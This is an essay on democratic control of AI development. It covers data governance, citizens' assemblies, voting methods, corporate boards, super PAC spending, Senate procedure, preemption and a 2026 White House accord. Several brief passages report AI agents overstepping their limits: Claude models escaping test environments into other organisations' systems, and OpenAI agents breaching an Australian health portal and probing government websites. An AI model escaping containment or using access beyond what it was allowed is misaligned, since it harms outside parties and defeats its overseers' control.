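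Jernite and colleagues (2022) designed such a body for language data in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, working alongside BigScience, an international project to train an open language model. Libraries, publishers and other providers would pass material to data hosts, institutions that store it under the laws of their own region. Developers would get access under agreements that limit how they use it. A stewardship organisation that includes the different parties would set common rules and coordinate the hosts.

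Consent would come partly from those agreements and partly from a right to object. People who hold rights in the material, or whose personal details appear in it, could ask a host to remove it. This is easier with a few known hosts than with copies scattered across dozens of companies. But removal affects only future training runs, because nobody can reliably take one person's writing out of a finished model. For an objection to apply to models already trained, the agreement would have to require retraining or set an expiry date for the model.

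Huang and Siddarth (2023), who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, have a somewhat different aim in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*. They worry that companies take value from shared resources such as Wikipedia and public code, give little back, and may fill the web with poor machine-written text. They think individual privacy rights and copyright are poorly suited to this problem because nobody owns the commons as a whole. They propose standard disclosure of training data, monitoring bodies funded by a consortium, and a duty for developers to contribute good data in return. Communities that supply data for the later stages of training could also own a share of the resulting model.

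Under the hosting arrangement, a group could refuse before training starts, while shared ownership would give members a vote on what happens afterwards. Shared owners would also receive part of the profits, which may make them less keen to restrict the product. Neither proposal is mainly about agency, so the people in charge of the data would have to choose to use their power to limit it.

### What refusal is worth now

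So far, websites have mostly refused AI crawlers one by one. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a single year, websites had fully closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, to AI crawlers. For its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. These restrictions rely largely on a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. EU law gives such refusals more force by letting rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining. Companies that collected the same pages earlier still have them, so new restrictions can harm a university or start-up more than they harm OpenAI.

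Licensing deals show that some data owners have leverage. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed the same year to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. But Reddit negotiated that price and keeps the money, and the people who wrote the posts had no vote on the sale. Licensing moves some power from AI companies to other companies, but it falls far short of collective governance.

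In June 2025, two American judges weakened authors' leverage. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, which requires no permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, around $3,000 per book, and kept its models. It now earns that much in about eight days. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought better-prepared authors would often win.

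European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed songwriters' rights because its models had memorised lyrics and could reproduce them. A week earlier, the English High Court had held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it had learned from. If the Munich view prevails, copyright owners may be able to demand changes to a finished model, whereas under the English view they can do little if the model was trained outside the country.

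Synthetic data, which models generate, reduces developers' need for permission to use human work. Microsoft used it for about 40% of the training mix of its Phi-4 model in 2024. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that models get worse when each generation learns only from the previous one's output. Developers can largely avoid this by mixing in human work, which they already have in large amounts.

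Unfortunately, synthetic data works best for agents. A company can let a model attempt a programming task a thousand times, run automatic tests on each attempt, and train the model on the attempts that pass, all without any author's consent. The commercial incentive to build agents is strongest in coding, where people who write books, articles and posts have little data left to withhold that companies need.

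Refusing to supply data is more powerful when the data is private and hard to imitate. A developer can't scrape hospital records from the web, and synthetic records would be a risky basis for a system that treats patients. Patients could place their records in a trust that licensed them only for systems that leave prescribing to doctors. A company that wanted the data would then have to build a system with less directness of impact. The trust would need the power to inspect the product and end the licence. Its members would also need a vote on the terms, or its board could trade the condition away for a higher fee.

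## Giving citizens a decision that binds

A vote by patients, residents or a random sample of the public changes what a company builds only if the company has to accept the result. AI companies have consulted the public repeatedly since 2022, but they have nearly always kept the right to ignore the answer.

### Six levels of public power

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for judging how much of a decision the public controls, based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a "unilateral authority", such as a company's management, decides alone. At each higher level, a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly, takes over one more part of the decision. The table applies the scale to a rule about which payments an AI agent may make without asking.

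| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rule |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel advises caution with large payments, and the company decides what that means |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which the company can change or veto only by a method fixed in advance | The panel sets a limit of $500, and the company may reject it only on grounds it published beforehand |
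| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The $500 limit applies unless it proves technically or legally impossible |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition is met | Every new model triggers a new panel with binding power |
| L5 | Decides how and when to use such processes | Public bodies that check one another decide when panels meet and what they may decide |

Even at L3, a company chooses whether to put a decision to citizens. It could hold binding votes on a chatbot's manners and never hold one on payments. At L4, the company no longer has that choice. This matters for agentic systems because a company has the least reason to ask citizens when their decision could cost it money.

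A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of a developer at L2 for releasing models and L4 for the document that describes how its models should behave. A binding decision can expire, for instance after two years.

A higher level of democratic control is not always better, because a binding vote by a badly informed or unrepresentative panel locks in its mistakes. Ovadya and colleagues would therefore first check the quality of the process, whether the public trusts it, and whether the authority can bind itself. Companies find it hard to bind themselves because managers who promise to obey a panel can usually withdraw the promise unless it is in a contract, charter or law.

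### What became of the consultations

Ovadya and colleagues judge that Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment took the company from L0 to L1 at most. The experiment could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, alter and reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them.

In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore reports that the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas than the one trained on Anthropic's own. But the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, she writes, was written by a small internal team with help from the model and a few outside experts. The company was therefore back at L0 for its most important statement of principles. It had also used an AI interviewer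 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their uses and hopes, but gave them no decision to make.

OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme, also from 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. The teams made no decisions about OpenAI's products. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on its rules for how models should behave and changed some of them, which is L1.

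Around the time of the grants, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project also consulted about 1,000 Americans. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said in a transcript from the ministry, moda, that the main message was that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable and nobody wanted it "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone".

Meta has given up more power, though not over AI. Its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4. The board's advice on general policy is only at L1, as were Meta's forums on AI. Unlike the forums, the board wasn't designed to represent the public. It does show that a company can set up a body that overrules it. But reversing a decision about one post has little effect on Meta, while a binding rule on agents could force it to give up a product.

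Governments have also mostly stayed at L1. TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes the "alignment assemblies" that Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project introduced, online forums where ordinary people discuss how to use and regulate AI. Taiwan planned to hold the first online in June 2023 and in person in July, using Polis, a tool that looks for statements that opposing groups agree on. According to moda, Tang credited vTaiwan, an earlier process that used Polis, with half a dozen laws and regulations, including one on Uber.

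In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss false information and AI-generated fraud. In July, the legislature passed a law requiring online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The assembly was formally at L1 because the legislature could have ignored it, but it evidently had more influence than most L1 consultations. The assembly discussed how fraudsters use AI and did not address how agentic a product may be.

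Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, asks whether consultations that companies commission are democratic oversight or "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". She objects, according to DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, that the labs set the agenda, that the public's answers don't bind them, and that some exercises used narrow samples or filtered out people who knew little about AI. The essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* include similar warnings about government websites that attracted participation but gave people no real influence.

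Chwalisz still considers the experiments useful building blocks. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies have information governments lack and can act faster, and that a public scale makes it easier to catch a company that overstates how democratic it is. These are good reasons to continue the experiments, but so far the record supports Chwalisz's suspicion. Participants in the companies' exercises on AI had no way to make a conclusion take effect if management disliked it.

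### Where in development people could vote

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that meaningful collective control has to cover every stage at which a developer makes consequential choices. They identify stages from the first idea to the finished system. Applied to agents, these could lead to the following votes:

- Authorising a use: should anyone build an agent that sets rents?
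- Collecting data: may a company train agents on recordings of employees at work?
- Labelling: who judges whether an agent should have stopped to ask, and what happens when the judges disagree?
- Choosing a model architecture: how much performance would people give up for a system that is easier to explain?
- Setting training objectives: should an agent lose points for deleting a file without permission, even if it finishes the task?
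- Adjusting behaviour in use: which actions need a person's approval?

The vote on training objectives may be the most valuable because it directly affects goal-directedness, which compute limits and approval rules do the least to restrain. An agent rewarded only for finishing its task will learn to treat a refused permission as an obstacle.

The public needn't understand every technical option. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people could state which properties they care about, or be represented by civil society organisations and regulators with the right expertise. Some groups might get more weight at some stages than at others. Bachmann and colleagues want these weights to be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that a company can't override the public by calling a choice technical. Someone still has to appoint that council, and they deliberately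 leave the design of such institutions to others.

Its tools come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Different stages need different kinds of vote. Multi-winner voting selects a set, such as 20 principles out of 200. Portioning divides a whole, such as the training data, among options, such as languages. Epistemic voting assumes that voters are trying to find a correct answer, as when several doctors label the same scan.

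### How the count can change the winner

Suppose a 100-member assembly has to choose how much autonomy to allow agents that handle household money. Under Low, the agent asks before every action. Under Medium, it asks before payments and anything else that is hard to undo. Under High, it acts alone and reports afterwards. The members fall into three groups:

| Group | Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
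|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | Low | Medium | High |
| Busy | 35 | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | 25 | Medium | High | Low |

If everyone votes for one option and the largest total decides, Low wins with 40 votes. If the top two go to a runoff, Medium drops out, its supporters switch to High, and High wins by 60 to 40. If the assembly compares the options in pairs, Medium wins, since it beats Low by 60 to 40 and High by 65 to 35. Each method produces a different winner from the same preferences.

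Medium has the best claim because a majority prefers it to each of the other two. Social choice theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. But the company could leave Medium off the ballot. High would then win by 60 to 40, and the company could truthfully announce that a majority had chosen it. This is why Chwalisz's complaint about agenda-setting matters even when a vote is binding.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the busy group changes its ranking to High, Low, Medium because it decides that under Medium, people will approve payments without reading them and feel safer than they are. Now Low beats Medium by 75 to 25, Medium beats High by 65 to 35, and High beats Low by 60 to 40. If the assembly votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

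A good voting rule would count every member equally, choose a Condorcet winner where one exists, never choose an option that everyone likes less than another, and never make an option lose because it gained support. It would also give members little reason to lie about their preferences. The runoff fails this last test because eight cautious members can avoid High by voting for Medium instead of their real favourite, Low, which then drops out.

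The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later showed that any rule under which at least three options can win either lets one voter always decide the result or sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences. An assembly should therefore fix its voting rule and its list of options before anyone knows how members will vote, and publish the full rankings afterwards.

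The assembly can also ask questions that are easier to settle. If every member has a preferred limit on unapproved payments and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the assembly can adopt the median. A majority would prefer the median to any other limit, and no member gains by exaggerating. This works for one number at a time. Voting on a package covering payments, running time and access to tools could bring back voting cycles, so it may be safer to vote on each separately.

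### An assembly for the pace of frontier AI

Eleven days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 23 September 2026) proposed letting a citizens' assembly decide whether it should. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of frontier developers and national governments. Landemore and Tang think companies and governments would accept a slower pace if they could trust their rivals to do the same, which requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators could provide the verification, but evaluators who are hired by the companies and judge models against the companies' own risk limits can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

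Landemore and Tang had made a similar case with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). If organisers drew 1,000 people by lot from the whole world, about 180 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 42 American. Such an assembly would represent the people AI affects far better than any existing body does. But the leading developers are in the United States, and Congress would be unlikely to accept as binding the decision of an assembly in which Americans held about 4% of the seats.

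Independence from companies would require separate funding, a right to choose which experts to hear, and access to facts that only the companies have. Independence from governments is harder. Organisers could not draw a random sample in China without the government's cooperation, and the members chosen there would still live under that government afterwards. Secret ballots would hide their votes but not what they say in discussion.

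The obvious power to give the assembly is control over the risk limits that evaluators apply, which companies now set. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang argues that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power should be redirected to them from systems beyond our understanding. An assembly that followed this approach could hold back highly agentic systems without slowing translation tools.

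Citizens chosen by lot have no courts or inspectors to enforce their decisions. Landemore's essay of August 2026 proposes a different global process. It would start with a public consultation, held through the AI companies' own chatbots, that could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would contribute to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace it. The result would bind only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but those who defied it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint research or chips. Landemore admits that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily.

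That would be L1 in Ovadya and colleagues' terms, a weak check on hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments. Tang's own comparison suggests that something stronger is necessary. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) recalls that investors did not force companies to replace refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer until the Montreal Protocol had set an end date. That treaty worked because states turned it into rules for companies.

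Two national assemblies show how much depends on what happens to an assembly's recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendation on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution, with 66% voting yes. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some immediately and parliament weakened others. A legislature could require its AI regulator to adopt an assembly's risk limit unless the legislature voted the limit down within, say, 60 days. That would be close to L2, and a company would have to obey the limit to sell in that country.

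Two projects have laid some of the groundwork, though neither has authority over a developer. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a global assembly was being set up, starting with climate. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI aims to make citizens' deliberation central to international AI governance and was designing community assemblies in September 2026.

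### Who can dismiss whom

Company directors can stop a product without waiting for a law or a treaty, so it matters who chooses them. OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public interest. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a tenant whose rent an AI agent has raised can't. The stockholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

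The duty also leaves directors much freedom, because public benefit status doesn't specify how much profit they should give up for safety. Kornbluh points out that Anthropic warned investors it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and could still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The table shows who appoints the people in charge. The entries for Anthropic's trustees are based on the company's 2023 description of its trust, and those for OpenAI reflect its October 2025 restructuring.

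| Who holds the power | Who can choose or replace them |
|---|---|
| Most of Anthropic's directors | Anthropic's trust |
| Anthropic's trustees | The trustees elect their successors, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust |
| The directors of OpenAI's company | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| The foundation's directors | The foundation's own board |
| The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Those states' voters |

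Nobody outside Anthropic and its investors has a vote in how the company is governed. The trustees have no financial stake, which may make them better guardians than investors would be, but the public can't remove them if they do the job badly. Anthropic could change this without a new law by letting a randomly chosen public panel elect some of the trustees.

OpenAI has a link to voters because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law, allowed the company's 2025 restructuring on conditions. A safety committee of the foundation can stop a release, and on safety matters the company's directors must consider its mission and not its stockholders' profits. If the foundation betrays its charitable purpose, the attorneys general can go to court, and voters can replace an attorney general who doesn't. But attorneys general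 can't write general rules for agents by enforcing a charity's purpose. They also answer only to voters in their two states, which have about 40 million residents in total.

A formal right to dismiss someone may have little effect in practice. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company depended on its employees and its largest investor. A public panel that dismissed a popular executive could meet the same resistance, so it would need legal backing.

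OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund themselves. It would coordinate testing before release and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new body has no such overseer.

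### The case against more participation

In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", Himmelreich argues that AI is not in itself the kind of power that needs democratic legitimation, and that public participation overlaps with existing institutions. He also objects that participation takes time and money, a burden that can be unjust when it falls on people with little of either. He adds that participants may overlook important moral questions, and that more participation is the wrong response to the injustices that led people to call for it.

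The legitimacy objection is a good argument against holding a vote on every AI product. It is less persuasive for decisions that meet the three conditions under which Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for democracy: the decision affects outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the resources the process requires. Releasing agents that can attack computers anywhere meets all three conditions, unlike releasing a spelling checker.

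Citizens' time limits how many decisions panels can make. If 1,000 agentic products a year each needed a panel of 100 people for five days, that would take 500,000 person-days a year, the equivalent of more than 2,000 people working full time. Assemblies should therefore set a few general rules and leave individual products to a regulator. Paying members and covering childcare would make the burden fairer.

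An assembly in the United States would duplicate little, because no federal regulator there has general authority over frontier models. Himmelreich's remedy is to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic. This is compatible with an assembly that sets a regulator's risk limits, and may be the better use of effort in countries that already have a capable regulator.

Another limit is how much citizens know about the question. The Marquis de Condorcet showed when a large group is likely to answer a factual question correctly. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding people makes the majority more reliable only when they do better than chance and don't share the same mistakes. A lay majority could easily be confident and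 wrong about whether a safeguard will stop an agent from escaping a test environment.

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests that assemblies could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. It would not have assemblies diagnose technical incidents. After OpenAI's agents probed government websites, for example, engineers would establish what had happened, and an assembly could say whether such an incident should halt training.

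The two kinds of question sometimes overlap. An assembly might, for example, accept a one-in-a-million risk of disaster without knowing that nobody can measure a risk that small. Members need to hear from experts who disagree with one another, and to be free to call experts the organisers didn't choose.

The hardest problem is deciding who counts as the public. If everyone affected should have a say, a frontier model's public includes nearly everyone alive and people not yet born. Anthropic consulted only Americans in its experiment with public principles, although it has users in at least 159 countries. A national legislature has the same defect, since it answers only to its own voters.

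Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This comparison is reassuring only if people can also correct decisions about AI later, which they can't do if the harm is irreversible. Using AI to collect the world's views adds another bias. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found that the answers of 25 frontier models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in 88 countries, and tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than exists worldwide.

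A worldwide majority could also impose its priorities on everyone else. Landemore expects people in the West to put more emphasis on privacy and precaution, and people in Africa and India to put more on development and control of data. She would report those differences instead of averaging them. Chwalisz prefers to start locally, partly because global bodies tend to produce vague principles that bind nobody.

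One workable way to divide decisions is by how far the harm reaches. Residents of Ohio can decide whether landlords there may let an agent set rents, and people elsewhere have little reason to object. But an agent that can break into computers in any country can harm people who have no say over its development. When OpenAI's agent breached an Australian health portal in June 2026, the patients could vote for Australia's parliament, but not for anyone who could have stopped OpenAI from training the agent.

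## Protecting the control from delay, capture and abuse

Even within one country, a majority can want a law for years without getting one. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that they want more regulation, but Congress still has not given any federal agency general authority over frontier models.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with polls from 1981 to 2002. Even when 80% of Americans favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. The paper also found that wealthy people and business groups had far more influence than average citizens. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree on most issues, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government followed.

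For AI, part of the explanation may be that people agree on regulation in general but not on a particular law. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found lawmakers divided even within their own parties. According to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026), Republicans disagreed about whether online platforms should be liable for harm to children, how to protect creators whose work AI companies train on, and what to do about data centres. Democrats were also divided, including over a moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed.

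If this is the main obstacle, each bill will have different opponents and none will have a clear majority. If a bill has enough support to pass both chambers but never gets a vote, the cause is more likely to be money or procedure.

### What the super PACs got for their money

Two rival networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describe the networks' aims and donors.

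| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Who pays | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Donors including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

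Anthropic itself has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money doesn't go to elections.

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. (Stan's figures, used in the table, add up to slightly more.) Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

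Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his attackers, and the winner wasn't an ally of the attackers on AI, so opponents of regulation didn't simply buy the seat. But the attackers' money may still have worked as a warning. A legislator in another state who is thinking of writing a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could attract $8 million of hostile spending.

The networks were much more cautious in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network in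 the closest races also lost.

Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, a tactic that makes a network look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI groups copied, reached a reported success rate of 92% by backing many candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races.

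These defeats are good evidence that money can't easily rescue a candidate whom voters associate with an unpopular industry, but weaker evidence that money has no influence. Republicans had a bad year, and some of the losers might have done even worse without the help. Winners in safe seats may also remember who supported them. And AI companies could afford to spend much more. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats is about what Anthropic took in every ten hours in the third quarter.

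Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. If other executives agree, they may spend more on lobbying, which is less visible to voters. A legislator who changes position after a donation, or a bill that loses a clause after a donor complains, would be a better sign of bought influence than an election result. The same test should apply to money spent in support of regulation, because Anthropic could benefit from rules that its competitors find harder to meet.

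### Objections, vetoes and the calendar

In the second half of September 2026, two senators, each acting alone, blocked three AI bills. Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's bill for a shutdown mechanism, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) and other outlets reported. Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board. The next day he blocked Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Both objectors and two of the three sponsors were Republicans.

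A senator who asks for unanimous consent is trying to skip the usual procedure. If another senator objects, the bill can still pass, but the majority leader must give it time on the floor and, in most cases, 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate. The shortcut is useful for uncontroversial business. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time, Belmore reports. Sponsors who expect an objection may ask anyway, because the request gets attention and puts the objector's name on record.

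Rand Paul cited risks and a need to understand AI regulation better, and *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) argued that he was right. That is a fair reason to hold hearings before passing a bill that senators have barely read. A senator who objects for that reason should be willing to name a date for the hearings or propose amendments, and one who does neither is probably using haste as an excuse to block the bill.

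A bill can fail for lack of time even when nobody objects to it. Duball (2026) counted only 33 days between 21 July and the end of the year when the House and Senate would both be working. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the new Congress begins in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms brings in members who want stricter AI rules, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain one if everyone votes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance to agree on a light-touch law. Without such a law, the stand-off could last until the next president takes office in January 2029.

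A veto by an elected president isn't in itself a failure of democracy. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and in one September poll they ranked AI last of 13 issues, so they can easily elect someone who opposes what they want on AI. To get what it wants, a majority has to care enough about AI to let the issue decide some votes.

### State laws and the case for one standard

With Congress deadlocked, states have passed most American laws on frontier developers. Preemption, in which national law overrides state or local law on the same matter, could nullify these laws.

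In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Semafor says Republican opposition defeated that year's effort in Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, Trump signed an executive order in December telling federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal funds, including money for broadband.

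An executive order can't override a state law; only Congress, the courts or an agency with authority from Congress can. But a threat to withhold broadband money may lead a poor state to drop a bill, even if no court ever rules on whether the threat is legal. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) noted that the order could be challenged in court and that administration officials faced criticism over it in Congress.

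Members of both parties proposed a more limited version in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other representatives. The draft would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

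The line between development and use would matter a great deal for agents. A state could still forbid landlords from letting an agent set rents without approval, but it probably couldn't require developers to train models to stop when a user refuses permission. A rule that an agent must ask before making payments could count as regulating either development or use, depending on whether the developer builds that behaviour into the model or into the software around it.

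There are good arguments for a single standard. Companies sell the same model in every state, so a strict law in California can decide what people in Texas get, although Texans can't vote there. According to IAPP, Cruz argues that the states threaten to burden start-ups, developers and users with heavy compliance costs. A catastrophe would also affect people outside the state where it began.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing minimum of protection into a maximum. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would also grow about a thousandfold in the three years before the states could act again.

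Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested in the same article that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. This is a sensible test, and anyone can apply it by listing the state duties that a bill removes, the federal duties that replace them, and when each change takes effect. A bill that suspends state laws at once and leaves the federal rules for later fails the test. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage.

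### The accord of 29 September

Instead of asking Congress for a law, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It should also make sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
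2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The reports go only to the board, so neither a regulator nor the public would see them. The accord creates no legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

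Its defenders see this as an advantage. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), argued that government should work with innovators instead of stifling them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president repeated that preference at the signing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions unanswered.

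A promise can also take effect immediately, while a law might take years. And companies sometimes admit their failures without being forced to. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

But customers can reward careful companies only if they can tell which ones are careful, and confidential reports to a board don't help them tell. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers, might pursue a company that broke the accord, but the terms are so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

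The accord also does almost nothing about the incentive to build more agentic systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. Nothing in the four layers would have hindered these products, since a company can audit a very agentic product as thoroughly as a simple one.

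Voluntary commitments can become the basis for a law or a substitute for one. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, but it doesn't commit anyone to doing so. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord will have become a substitute for law if officials begin to cite it as a reason not to legislate.

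### When companies help to write the rules

A law can fail after it passes if the regulator comes to serve the industry. This capture rarely requires bribery, because a regulator depends on companies for information, hires their former employees, and hears from them every day but seldom from tenants.

The government's voluntary review of new models has some of the warning signs. According to Fortune (2026), the administration announced in early August 2026 that it had finished the review's framework, but did not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft and sent edits in late July. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than these three.

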